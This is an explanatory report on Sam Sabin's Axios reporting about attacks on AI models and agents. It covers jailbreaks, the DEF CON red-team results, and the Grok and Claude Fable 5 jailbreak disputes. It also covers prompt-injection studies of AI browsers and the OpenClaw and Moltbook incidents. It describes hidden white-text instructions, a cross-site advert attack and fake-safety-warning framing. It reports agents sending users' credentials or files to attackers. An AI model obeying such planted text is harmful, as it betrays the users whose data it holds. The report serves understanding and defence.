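# Sam Sabin's Axios reporting on security weaknesses in AI models and AI agents

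## Sabin's beat and the weaknesses she reports on

Sam Sabin is the cybersecurity reporter at Axios, an American news company that publishes short, bulleted articles. She writes its weekly newsletter, Future of Cybersecurity, and part of her beat is the security of AI systems themselves. She has reported on people who talk chatbots into breaking their developers' rules, text that strangers plant in web pages and messages to hijack AI assistants, data leaking from AI tools, and companies' worries about software that acts inside their networks with little supervision. Some of these stories are based on researchers' tests, some on observation of systems in use, and others on what security executives expect to happen.

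### Career and newsletters

Sabin came to cybersecurity from policy reporting. In a spring 2024 interview, she told Dave Reddy, host of the podcast *Pressing Matters*, that she studied journalism and political science at the University of North Carolina and then covered startups for DC Inno, a local business publication in Washington. She joined Morning Consult, a polling firm that then had a newsroom, in 2018 and moved to technology policy the next year. Politico hired her in 2021 to cover cybersecurity. She started the week of the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline, and recalled not knowing what "operational technology" meant (the computers that run industrial machinery). A year of writing Politico's daily cybersecurity newsletter burned her out, and she moved to Axios in July 2022.

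In *Codebook*, the twice-weekly newsletter she relaunched on 16 August 2022, Sabin complained that insider language makes it too easy for outsiders to ignore major hacks, and she asked readers to call her out whenever she used it (Sabin, 2022). On 4 March 2025 she launched its weekly successor, *Future of Cybersecurity*, and described her readers as executives learning to fend off hackers, federal officials trying to help them, and curious people in between (Sabin, 2025). Many of those readers buy software or write the rules for it, and her items on AI often end with what a company should do.

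### How an Axios item works

Axios calls its house style Smart Brevity. Items are mostly bullet points, with bold labels that show what kind of statement comes next. Axios HQ, a separate company that sells software for writing in this style, explains in *Axioms cut read time and boost comprehension* that "Why it matters" gives the context a reader needs and "Yes, but" qualifies or counters a point. Sabin also uses "Threat level" for how serious a danger is, and "Reality check", which usually makes the story less alarming.

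Sabin told Reddy she worries that readers who constantly hear how afraid they should be will go numb or decide they can do nothing. The style suits that concern because the labels let her report a warning and its limits in the same item. But the two appear in separate paragraphs, so a hurried reader can read one and miss the other.

*Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026), a short item of 13 October 2026, shows the pattern. Sabin reported figures from Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines. In July Censys had found nearly 268,000 publicly reachable systems running AI-related software, up 63% from roughly 164,000 the previous October. Under "Why it matters", Sabin wrote that companies will have to inventory, patch and secure all this software. Under "Threat level", Sabin warned that many of the tools connect to sensitive corporate data and could give hackers a way in.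 Sabin also reported some 77,000 installations of n8n, a program for automating office tasks, in versions with a recently disclosed critical flaw. Near the end, under "Yes, but", Sabin conceded that the findings do not establish whether hackers could exploit those systems. This greatly limits what the item supports, because Censys measured exposure and nobody in the item reported a break-in.

The labels sometimes move from reassurance to warning. In the 23 September 2025 issue of Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, "Reality check" introduced the reassurance that tools for defending against AI-driven threats already exist, and "Yes, but" introduced the warning that no one really knows what AI tools will be capable of a year later.

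### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

News about "AI and cybersecurity" mixes attacks on AI systems with attacks that use AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, separates them in a draft guide for organisations. It lists "Secure" (protecting the components of AI systems), "Thwart" (stopping attacks that use AI) and AI-assisted defence as different areas. Sabin covers all three, but this report is about attacks on AI systems.

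Much of Sabin's AI coverage falls outside the subject of weaknesses in AI models and agents. The first issue of Future of Cybersecurity carried her item on tests at the research organisation Mitre, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek correctly answered more than 90% of questions about offensive hacking. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) covers a Cisco study of prompt histories that hackers accidentally left exposed online. The researchers found the hackers using commercial AI models to write malware and hunt for software flaws. In both stories, AI is a tool for attackers. The two subjects do overlap, since some of the hackers in the Cisco study appeared to be using AI accounts stolen from companies, and someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack may first have to defeat the model's protections.

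The September 2025 issue covered both subjects in one item, and the argument there was that securing AI looks no different from securing any other business software. The examples in Axios' newsletter support this up to a point. Researchers could read chats with McDonald's AI hiring bot because the administrator's password was still "123456", and other researchers found hundreds of misconfigured servers of the kind that connect AI models to data sources. In both cases the fault was in the ordinary software around the model, and ordinary precautions would have prevented it. But a better password does not stop an attack that works through the text a model processes, as the two best-known attacks on AI models do.

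### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A model's guardrails are its training to refuse certain requests and the filters and rules developers add around it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to ignore these guardrails. The usual method, as the Washington think tank CNAS explains in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), is to wrap a forbidden request in extra text that tricks the system into answering. An early example, "Do Anything Now", worked on ChatGPT for almost any forbidden subject, from hacking to weapons. CNAS calls such a jailbreak universal. A non-universal one works for only one or a few prompts, and the difference matters for interpreting headlines about a "jailbroken" model.

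In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that a model will read, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is the victim here and may never learn of the attack.

The security company Pillar Security points out in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that two widely used catalogues of AI attacks, from OWASP and Mitre, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", objects to merging the two. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse them tend to ignore prompt injection, because they do not see it as their problem if a chatbot embarrasses its maker by giving out a recipe for napalm. He says they miss that attackers can use prompt injection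 to steal from the developers' own customers.

### One inbox, step by step

In an invented example, Maria runs the office of a small building firm and uses an AI assistant that can search her mailbox and send messages. She asks it to summarise her twelve unread emails.

The program around the model fetches the emails and assembles one long text. The developer's instructions come first, including how to call the search and send functions. Maria's request comes next, followed by the full text of the twelve emails.

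The ninth email is from a stranger. Maria would see a polite question about the price of a roof. The email also contains an instruction below the question, in white text on a white background. It tells any assistant handling the mailbox to find the latest payroll file, send it to an outside address, and leave this email out of the summary. Maria can't see the instruction, but the model still receives it because the program passes on the text without its colour.

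The model's training makes it likely to act on instructions, and the ninth email contains one. Its output can vary between runs, so it might write an ordinary summary, or it might call the search function and then the send function, with the payroll file attached. These calls look exactly like the ones Maria's own requests produce, so the program carries them out using her permissions, and she receives a summary of eleven emails.

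Maria did nothing wrong. If she had typed a trick prompt herself to make the assistant write a convincing fake message from a bank, that would have been a jailbreak, and the victims would have been other people.

### Why a filter does not settle it

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. The lasting fix was to separate commands from data, so that the database never treats a visitor's entry as a command. In December 2025, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this fix is not available for language models. A model receives instructions and data in the same text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in way to mark Maria's request as an instruction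 and the stranger's email as data.

Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions from the right place, label outside content as data, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. They make attacks harder but do not rule them out, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He thinks the problem may never go away as completely as SQL injection can. Willison is blunter about products that advertise a 95% detection rate. He considers that a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

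The harm depends on what the model can do. If Maria's assistant had no tools, the hidden sentence could at worst corrupt the summary. If it could search but not send anything out, the payroll figures might appear on her own screen, but they wouldn't be stolen. If it could also send data out, the attacker could get the figures. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". He warns that blocking email isn't enough, because loading an image from a web address can also carry stolen data. He lists fourteen AI products in which this kind of attack worked between April 2023 and February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. This protected users but left the models about as easy to mislead as before.

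This is why the attack matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, email or a command line, with little human review. In May, Sabin (2025) described agents in *Future of Cybersecurity* as software that acts autonomously and that companies now need to manage like employees. In February 2026, she explained prompt injection using the example of a social network for AI agents. Each post there can act as a prompt for someone's copy of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, so a post with hidden instructions can trick that agent into sharing sensitive data (Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, 2026). Agents can also go wrong because of misaligned instructions or errors that compound over many steps, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

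Taking away an assistant's tools, even some of the time, makes it safer but less useful. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. Under this rule, Maria's assistant could not search her files or send anything while reading a stranger's email. That would prevent the payroll theft, but the assistant could no longer look up the firm's prices and answer the stranger, which is the sort of job people want an assistant for. Lawrence (2025), in *AI Injection Attacks*, a post by a Microsoft security specialist writing in a personal capacity, makes the same point about sandboxes, which cut a program off from everything else on a machine. A fully sandboxed agent can do little damage, but it cannot book a restaurant table or send a calendar reminder. A year later, Sabin's newsletter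 led with this problem. Sabin wrote that agents often need outside tools and data to do their work, and that with this access they can take unintended actions without breaking out of the sandbox.

### Model weights

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that its developer set through training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

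Most people use the leading commercial models by sending text to servers that the company controls, so the company can fix weaknesses or cut off access. CNAS recounts that in June 2026, Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model with strong hacking abilities, when US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and elsewhere had jailbroken it. The severity of the jailbreak remained in dispute, and Anthropic called it narrow and non-universal. After the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, Anthropic cut off public access altogether. CNAS also lists milder measures, such as patching the particular jailbreak or admitting only users with a verified identity.

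None of them works on a copy stored on someone else's disk. That copy runs without a connection to the developer, so the developer can't shut it off, and its holder can duplicate it at will and ignore any corrected version. Filters that the company ran on its servers do not come with the weights, and the holder can weaken the model's built-in refusals by training it further. A developer accepts all this in advance when it releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The same situation arises for a closed model if someone steals the weights, and the company can't lock the thief out as it could by changing a stolen password.

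## Researchers' tests of chatbots and AI browsers

### The DEF CON challenge

In August 2023, thousands of hackers at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, spent a weekend attacking chatbots with the approval of the White House and the companies that had built them. Sabin led her newsletter with the event as it began. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and its partners published the results in April 2024. According to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules*, about 2,200 people attempted 21 challenges against eight models. In 2,702 conversations, or 15.5%, they got a model to break its rules or reveal information it should have protected. Axios published no response from the developers.

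These figures imply about 17,400 conversations, or eight per participant, with each participant succeeding slightly more than once on average. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that participants worked in fifty-minute sessions. Axios called the contest between attackers and developers a cat-and-mouse game that the mice were winning, though a single event can't show which side is gaining.

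The 15.5% includes factual errors that participants drew out on purpose, so it isn't a jailbreak rate either. One participant asked a model for Florida's economic output in 2500 and got a figure. Another had a model play a politician and got a speech that dated the 2008 financial crisis to 2005. Neither had to get past a refusal to help with something dangerous.

Telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, probably the best-known trick at the time, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking it to explain its reasoning step by step worked in 28% of 175 attempts. Axios listed role-play among the most successful approaches, but only 9.8% of the 2,413 attempts that opened by giving the model a role succeeded, which is below the overall rate. The organisers concluded that attacks are hard to tell from acceptable use, since asking a chatbot for a story is acceptable in itself.

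Developers have since made jailbreaks much harder to find, although attackers and defenders have each had the advantage at times. CNAS reports that by January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences had withstood 198,000 attempts, over more than 1,700 hours of red teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), without a universal jailbreak. The next month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published an automated method that refines an attack using only the model's responses. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

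### The Grok image jailbreak

On 14 July 2026, Sabin reported that a jailbreak for ChatGPT's image generator also worked on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Researchers at Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, had found a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content but led Grok to produce images of nude women and bloody body parts. They sent Axios a video of it working the previous weekend. Axios also ran the story separately as *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*.

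Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it. Mindgard said in response that repeated attempts can eventually produce prohibited images. SpaceXAI did not respond to Sabin, but it warns users in its terms of service that some prompts may lead to sexual or violent output.

The two results are compatible because a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. Suppose, for illustration, that each try has an independent 5% chance of producing a forbidden image. Someone who tries the prompt five times then has a 77% chance of getting only refusals, while sixty tries give a 95% chance of at least one forbidden image.

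Mindgard's images show that Grok's guardrails can fail, but not how often, since Sabin's story gives no count of attempts. The refusals that Axios saw show that the prompt doesn't always work, but they reveal little about its success rate. Even a prompt that works a quarter of the time could be refused ten times in a row. SpaceXAI might also have changed something after Mindgard made its video, and people outside the company couldn't tell whether the refusals came from a fix or from chance.

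A low failure rate protects people who might come across such images by accident, but it does little to stop someone who is willing to keep trying. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios he expected the technique could also produce fake images of real people, but the story doesn't report a test of this.

A week earlier, Sabin had covered a more conventional chatbot flaw. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that an attacker who compromised one customer-service bot on Google's Dialogflow CX platform could read its conversations, impersonate it and sometimes interfere with other bots in the same project. Varonis found the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished fixing it in June 2026. Google could fix it completely because it was in the software around the model. Neither company found evidence that anyone had exploited it.

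### ChatGPT Atlas at its launch

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in AI model that can read pages and act on them for the user. OpenAI released one, ChatGPT Atlas, for Macs in October 2025. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* covered two worries.

The privacy worry was about "memories", the notes that Atlas builds from a user's searches to infer, for example, that someone is planning a trip. Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Atlas had stored her queries about sexual and reproductive health services, along with the name of a real doctor. Prosecutors in American states that restrict abortion have used such searches. OpenAI replied that it had improved its systems and that Atlas isn't meant to remember details of medical care. Users can delete memories or exclude particular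 websites.

The security worry was prompt injection. Researchers at the security company SquareX said they had tricked Atlas into visiting a malicious copy of the login page of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Axios didn't report that the researchers stole a password or money in the test. Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a report on prompt injection in AI browsers, including Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity. Axios also warned that hidden text on a website could lead Atlas to book a hotel room, delete files or message a user's contacts, but described no test in which this happened.

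OpenAI said it had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, barred the agent from running code, downloading files or using autofill data, and required users to watch while the agent did some sensitive tasks. But Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, conceded that prompt injection was still largely an "unsolved security problem" and that attackers would put significant time and resources into exploiting it.

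### Later tests of AI browsers

Later work has supported Stuckey's warning, beginning with his own company's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an AI model that the company had trained to attack Atlas. The model writes a hidden instruction, runs it against a simulated copy of the browser agent, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, then revises the instruction and tries again. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked Atlas to write an out-of-office reply, Atlas instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

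OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users, but wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The post gives no success rates before or after the update, so it is hard to tell how much the training helped. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) cites Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who said that red teaming catches obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem in place until there are clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow.

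In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington studied AI browsers in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They assumed that some prompt injections will succeed and asked what the browser would then let an attacker do. Ordinary browsers limit the damage from a malicious site with the same-origin policy, a rule from 1995 that stops one website from reading or changing the content of another. The rule applies even when one site is embedded in the other, such as an advert in a webmail page.

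An AI agent can carry information across this barrier. In the attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe, a user opens a page that contains a malicious advert and asks the agent for a summary. The agent reads the whole page, including an instruction in the advert to enter the summary into the advert's own form, which sends whatever it receives to the attacker. The advert never reads the user's emails itself, so the browser has nothing to block. The protection between the two sites then depends on the model's resistance to prompt injection.

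Roesner and Kohlbrenner built test pages and tried them by hand on seven products. They demonstrated the data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, where it acts for the user. Three other products met the conditions for the attack, but their models refused the simple instructions in the test.

| Product | Reads content embedded from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Obeyed the test page | Company's response |
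| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Declined the report |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | Acknowledged it |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | No reply |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | Accounts differ |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | Acknowledged it |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | Acknowledged it |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No reply |

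OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. This objection has some merit, because in the test of obedience the user asked the agent to do what the page said, which is easier for an attacker than overriding a user who wanted something else. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that the refusals by the other three are also weak evidence of safety, because the researchers weren't trying to write sophisticated injections. They wrote that Perplexity had not replied, but the University of Washington later announced that Perplexity had declined the report.

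Several agents in the study also mixed information from different sites in their chat history, which raises a second concern about memories. A fake bank page could add a false phone number to that history, and the agent might give it to the user weeks later with no sign of where it came from. The agent only needs to have read the page once, even if the page contains no hidden instructions.

Microsoft helped fund the research with gifts. Its Edge browser was among those that kept embedded content away from the agent, but the researchers reported that Edge's Copilot was the only agent that freely read tabs from different sites. They recommend that people avoid AI browsers for now. The safest product they tested, Firefox AI Mode, was also the least capable, since it does little more than summarise a page when the user clicks a button.

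Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the design. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working attacks but does not name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) found that the traditional same-origin policy does not stop data from flowing between sites without authorisation in these browsers.

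In June 2026, the browser security company LayerX demonstrated an injection that worked on six products, something the Washington study had mostly lacked. According to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), LayerX built a web page posing as a puzzle game that rewarded wrong answers. Once an agent began acting as if normal rules didn't apply, the game sent it to the user's private code repository and told it to copy the login credentials stored there. All six products copied the credentials and sent them to the attacker without flagging a problem. The credentials were a harmless text file that LayerX had put there for the test.

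According to LayerX, which sells protection against such attacks, OpenAI fixed the flaw in Atlas, Anthropic's attempted fix for its Claude extension failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. LayerX also says the makers of three smaller products, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, did not respond. Mascellino doesn't say when LayerX ran the tests, so it is unclear whether Atlas already had its December update. Still, the result makes the refusals in the Washington study less reassuring, because Comet and Claude both refused a simple instruction there but followed LayerX's game.

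In August 2026, Zenity Labs showed an attack on five AI browsers, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's, that required only a visit to a compromised page. Heath Callahan reported for Forkast News that some vendors declined to patch the vulnerability.

*Voluntary Servitude* (2026), a paper from November, measured how much the wording matters. The researchers planted text on a review page and asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times per attack. Plain injected instructions never got Comet to choose the attacker's listing, but text that imitated a safety warning succeeded in 60% of trials. The same change raised the success rate from 20% to 100% in Edge and from zero to 20% in OpenAI's Codex browser. Brave's assistant chose the listing every time under both attacks. A bad recommendation is far less serious than a stolen password, but as at DEF CON, some models that ignored a blunt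 order complied when the framing was more plausible, so a test that uses only blunt orders is a poor guide to safety.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The jailbreak with the largest consequences in Sabin's coverage involved Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 9 June 2026, Sabin reported the release of the model, which blocked some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filter would also catch some legitimate security work. Three days later, the US government issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model.

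In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Sabin described what Amazon's researchers had found. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said that a jailbreak allowed Fable to write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a software flaw is real. Attackers can build on these programs, but security teams also use them to understand and fix flaws. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter against the restrictions that nearly 150 security leaders signed. He told Sabin that the findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models.

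Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, went further and disputed that the guardrails had failed. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, quotes her account of Amazon's test. The researchers gave Fable code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that this was "the model working as intended". Anthropic had given her a copy of the findings and asked for her opinion. She said the company wasn't paying her, though she had also signed Stamos's letter.

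Whether this was a jailbreak depends on what the guardrails were for. Anthropic wanted Fable to help with ordinary programming but refuse requests to hunt for vulnerabilities, and nobody can repair a flaw without finding it first. The researchers used a permitted request to get much of what the model had refused to give them directly. Moussouris is right that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. For the same reason, the refusal gave less protection than it seemed to.

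CNAS proposes four measures of a jailbreak's severity: how many kinds of request it works for, whether it holds up over long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could reproduce it. According to published accounts, Amazon's method was narrow, and people did much of the work by hand. Stamos told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only Anthropic's restricted Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. The signatories added that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could do the same as Fable. The method rates as severe only on the last measure, since almost anyone can ask a model to fix some code.

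CNAS also mentions a result that looks more serious. Anthropic had reported in Fable's documentation that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

The government's supporters objected more to Anthropic's conduct than to the jailbreak. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that Anthropic dismissed the government when it passed on concerns from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. An official had also told Axios that Anthropic declined a request to delay the release. These points are relevant to whether the company behaved responsibly, but not to how dangerous the jailbreak was.

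On 23 June, Sabin asked why OpenAI had just released an updated security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, without similar trouble. The model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Neither the White House nor OpenAI answered her. The comparison is little help in judging Fable, which Anthropic had opened to the general public, whereas OpenAI vets users of its less restricted security models.

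Fable returned on 1 July with new filters. By then Amazon, which had raised the alarm, had found the same behaviour in every leading model it tested, including its own, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. That supports Stamos's claim that the weakness wasn't particular to Anthropic. The following week, Sabin reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard way to rate jailbreaks by the harm they lead to, not just by whether they are possible.

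## Incidents and exposure in AI agents already in use

### OpenClaw

In most of these tests, researchers attacked their own accounts and planted their own bait. In January 2026, Sabin began covering an agent that people had already connected to their real email and files. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, had released it as Clawdbot the previous November. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns about the name's similarity to "Claude", and had renamed it again, to OpenClaw, by the end of that week.

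Sabin wrote about the agent on 29 January in Axios' *Silicon Valley's latest AI fixation poses early security test*. A user texts the agent from a phone, and it checks in for a flight through a browser on the user's computer or finds a new time for a meeting. Some users had it negotiate with car dealers. It has full shell access, so it can run any command its user could type. It can read and write files and use the browser, calendar and inbox, including login credentials, and it keeps a lasting memory of what it has done. A typical installation therefore has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

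Data can also leak without an attacker, when an agent does exactly what its user wants. Balilti (2026), in *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*, a post for Token Security, gives a hypothetical example. An employee runs the agent on a personal laptop, connects it to their employer's Slack workspace, and asks it over WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue. The agent searches the employer's messages and documents and sends the answer to WhatsApp. This bypasses the employer's controls on outgoing data and leaves no record that its security team can check.

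Under "Threat level", Sabin reported that a researcher had found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed or misconfigured on the public internet. An intruder could read the owner's conversations, copy API keys (the secret codes that give one program access to another's service) and, in some cases, take over the agent. The researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, later tested the site where users share add-ons called skills. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he uploaded a skill called "What Would Elon Do" and used a script to add 4,000 fake downloads to make it look popular. When people ran it, it displayed a harmless message telling them they had been hacked.

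Criminals soon did the same thing for money. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports that researchers found 14 fake skills, uploaded within days, that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected computers. One reached the site's front page and got users to paste in a command that downloaded scripts for stealing data or cryptocurrency. These attacks are better evidence of danger than a demonstration, although Nolan does not say how many people lost anything. A model that resists prompt injection is little help here, because the user installs the malicious code or runs the command.

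Sabin added the caveat that OpenClaw took considerable technical skill to install, which limited it mostly to sophisticated users. Security experts advised those users to run it on a separate machine. O'Reilly told 404 Media that Steinberger had responded quickly to his reports, and that he considered the risk "manageable" but not solvable, because an agent needs access to things to be useful. He added that every flaw he had found was of a kind that had affected ordinary software for decades.

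### The 22% and 70% figures

Sabin reported that 22% of Token Security's customers already had employees using OpenClaw. The company sells software that finds AI agents on corporate networks and limits what they can reach. Balilti wrote that the company reached the figure in less than a week of analysis, but did not give the number of customers, their size or the method of detection. Balilti's post ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration.

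The 22% is a share of companies, not employees, and a company with one user counts as much as one with hundreds. If every customer had 1,000 employees and one employee in 4,000 used OpenClaw, spread at random, about 22% of the companies would have at least one user. The figure is therefore compatible with very rare use. Even one user can matter a great deal, though, if that person has connected the agent to the company's files. Sabin wrote that the employees were likely acting without their IT departments' approval, whereas Balilti wrote only that the use was potentially outside the security team's view.

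In her newsletter of 3 February, Sabin wrote that injection attacks on OpenClaw had succeeded 70% of the time in a test by ZeroLeaks two days earlier. The figure is hard to interpret because she did not say which model was running the agent, how many attacks the test included or what counted as success. The model matters because OpenClaw works with models from several companies.

The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* describes developer Lucas Valbuena's test with the same tool. OpenClaw scored 2 out of 100 for security with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 91% of injection attacks succeeded. It scored 4 with OpenAI's Codex 5.1 Max and 39 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Sabin's 70% figure may come from a different model or another run. Valbuena also found that people who could talk to an agent could often extract its instructions, tool settings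 and memory files. These leaks are less serious than an emptied inbox.

By contrast, every attack failed in a later challenge described by Willison (2026). Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw test agent and try to make it reveal a secret, and about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts. The agent ran on Opus 4.6, a newer model than any in Valbuena's test, and Irarrázaval had told it never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. Willison called the result surprising but in line with what he had seen himself.

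The challenge doesn't prove that OpenClaw became safe. The attackers had one route in and one target, and the agent had rules written for that attack. Someone who connects the agent to web pages and group chats, with a cheaper model and no such rules, has much less protection. But the 70% rate isn't necessarily a lasting property of OpenClaw, since the choice of model and a few lines of instructions seem to change it enormously. The project also released a large security update the day after the test that Sabin cited.

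### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened the same week OpenClaw became popular. Agents posted about religion and their own purpose while people watched. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, said he wrote none of its code himself and left that to AI.

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the code the site sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to its database. That is normal with the database service Schlicht used, and it is safe as long as the database has rules about which records each visitor may see. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so Wiz's researchers, who found the key within minutes of browsing the site, could use it to read and change everything.

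The database held 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and login tokens for 1.5 million agents. Anyone with an agent's token could post under its name. Some of the conversations contained API keys for OpenAI's services, so the mistake at Moltbook also exposed OpenAI accounts. O'Reilly, who found the same flaw independently, pointed out that an impostor could have posted as the agent of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with 1.9 million followers on X.

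The ability to change posts was arguably worse than the leak. An agent may treat a post as a prompt, so an attacker can always write one with hidden instructions and hope that agents read it. An attacker with write access to the database could instead put the instructions into already popular posts from well-known agents. A copy of OpenClaw that followed them would do so with full access to its owner's machine. Wiz replaced the text of one live post with a harmless message, which confirmed that posts could be changed. It did not test whether agents would follow a malicious post, and it did not report that anyone else had tried.

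When Wiz contacted Moltbook late on 31 January, anyone could have taken over any agent on the site. Moltbook's first repair protected the agents' tokens but left posts open to changes for another 75 minutes. Wiz then found a further exposed list of nearly 30,000 email addresses. Moltbook closed the last hole a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. On 2 February, Schlicht said on an online talk show that he wanted Moltbook to provide a "central AI identity" that agents could use to prove who they were on other sites.

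Wiz also found in the database that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 each. Moltbook did not limit registrations, and Gal Nagli of Wiz told Nolan that he could register a million agents in minutes. The site had no way to distinguish an AI agent from a person using a script. The 1.5 million figure is therefore a count of registrations, and the number of working agents is unknown.

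Sabin opened her newsletter with 1.5 million agents joining Moltbook, under the headline "The autonomous world is here. No one is ready." Further down, she reported that 17,000 people were running them. Her "Reality check" said that the agents had not gone completely rogue and that humans still created and directed them. Axios' later web version, *The autonomous world is arriving. No one is ready*, has the same reality check and figures, but its headline says "is arriving" instead of "is here". The new wording fits the evidence better, because a site where 17,000 people run fleets of bots is a weak example of an autonomous world.

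"No one is ready" can be true even if humans direct the agents, since a company may be unprepared for what its employees have installed. But Sabin supported the claim only with Token Security's figure, a warning from the research firm Gartner and the faults of one hastily built website, none of which measures how well companies control their agents. Joel Finkelstein, who directs the Network Contagion Research Institute, told Sabin about a narrower concern that depends on humans being in charge. A person can start some behaviour through agents, let it spread and then blame the system.

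### What a count of exposed systems measures

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 OpenClaw installations exposed to the public internet on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. In October, Sabin reported that Censys had found more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels. These were among the nearly 268,000 systems it counted across 44 AI-related products. The most common product was n8n, with nearly 114,000 installations.

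The true number of n8n installations with a critical flaw could be higher than Sabin's figure of roughly 77,000, which leaves out those whose version Censys couldn't determine. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys could read the version on 89% of exposed servers, and that 76% of those were running an affected release. A break-in could also spread to the services n8n connects, such as Slack, Google Drive and databases, because n8n stores their credentials.

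The growth trend is more reliable than the total number of systems. In an earlier preview of the same research, Censys (2026) reported over 294,000 internet addresses running 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000. The final count was lower even though it covered one more product, but the growth rate hardly changed, from about 61% in the preview to 63% in the final version.

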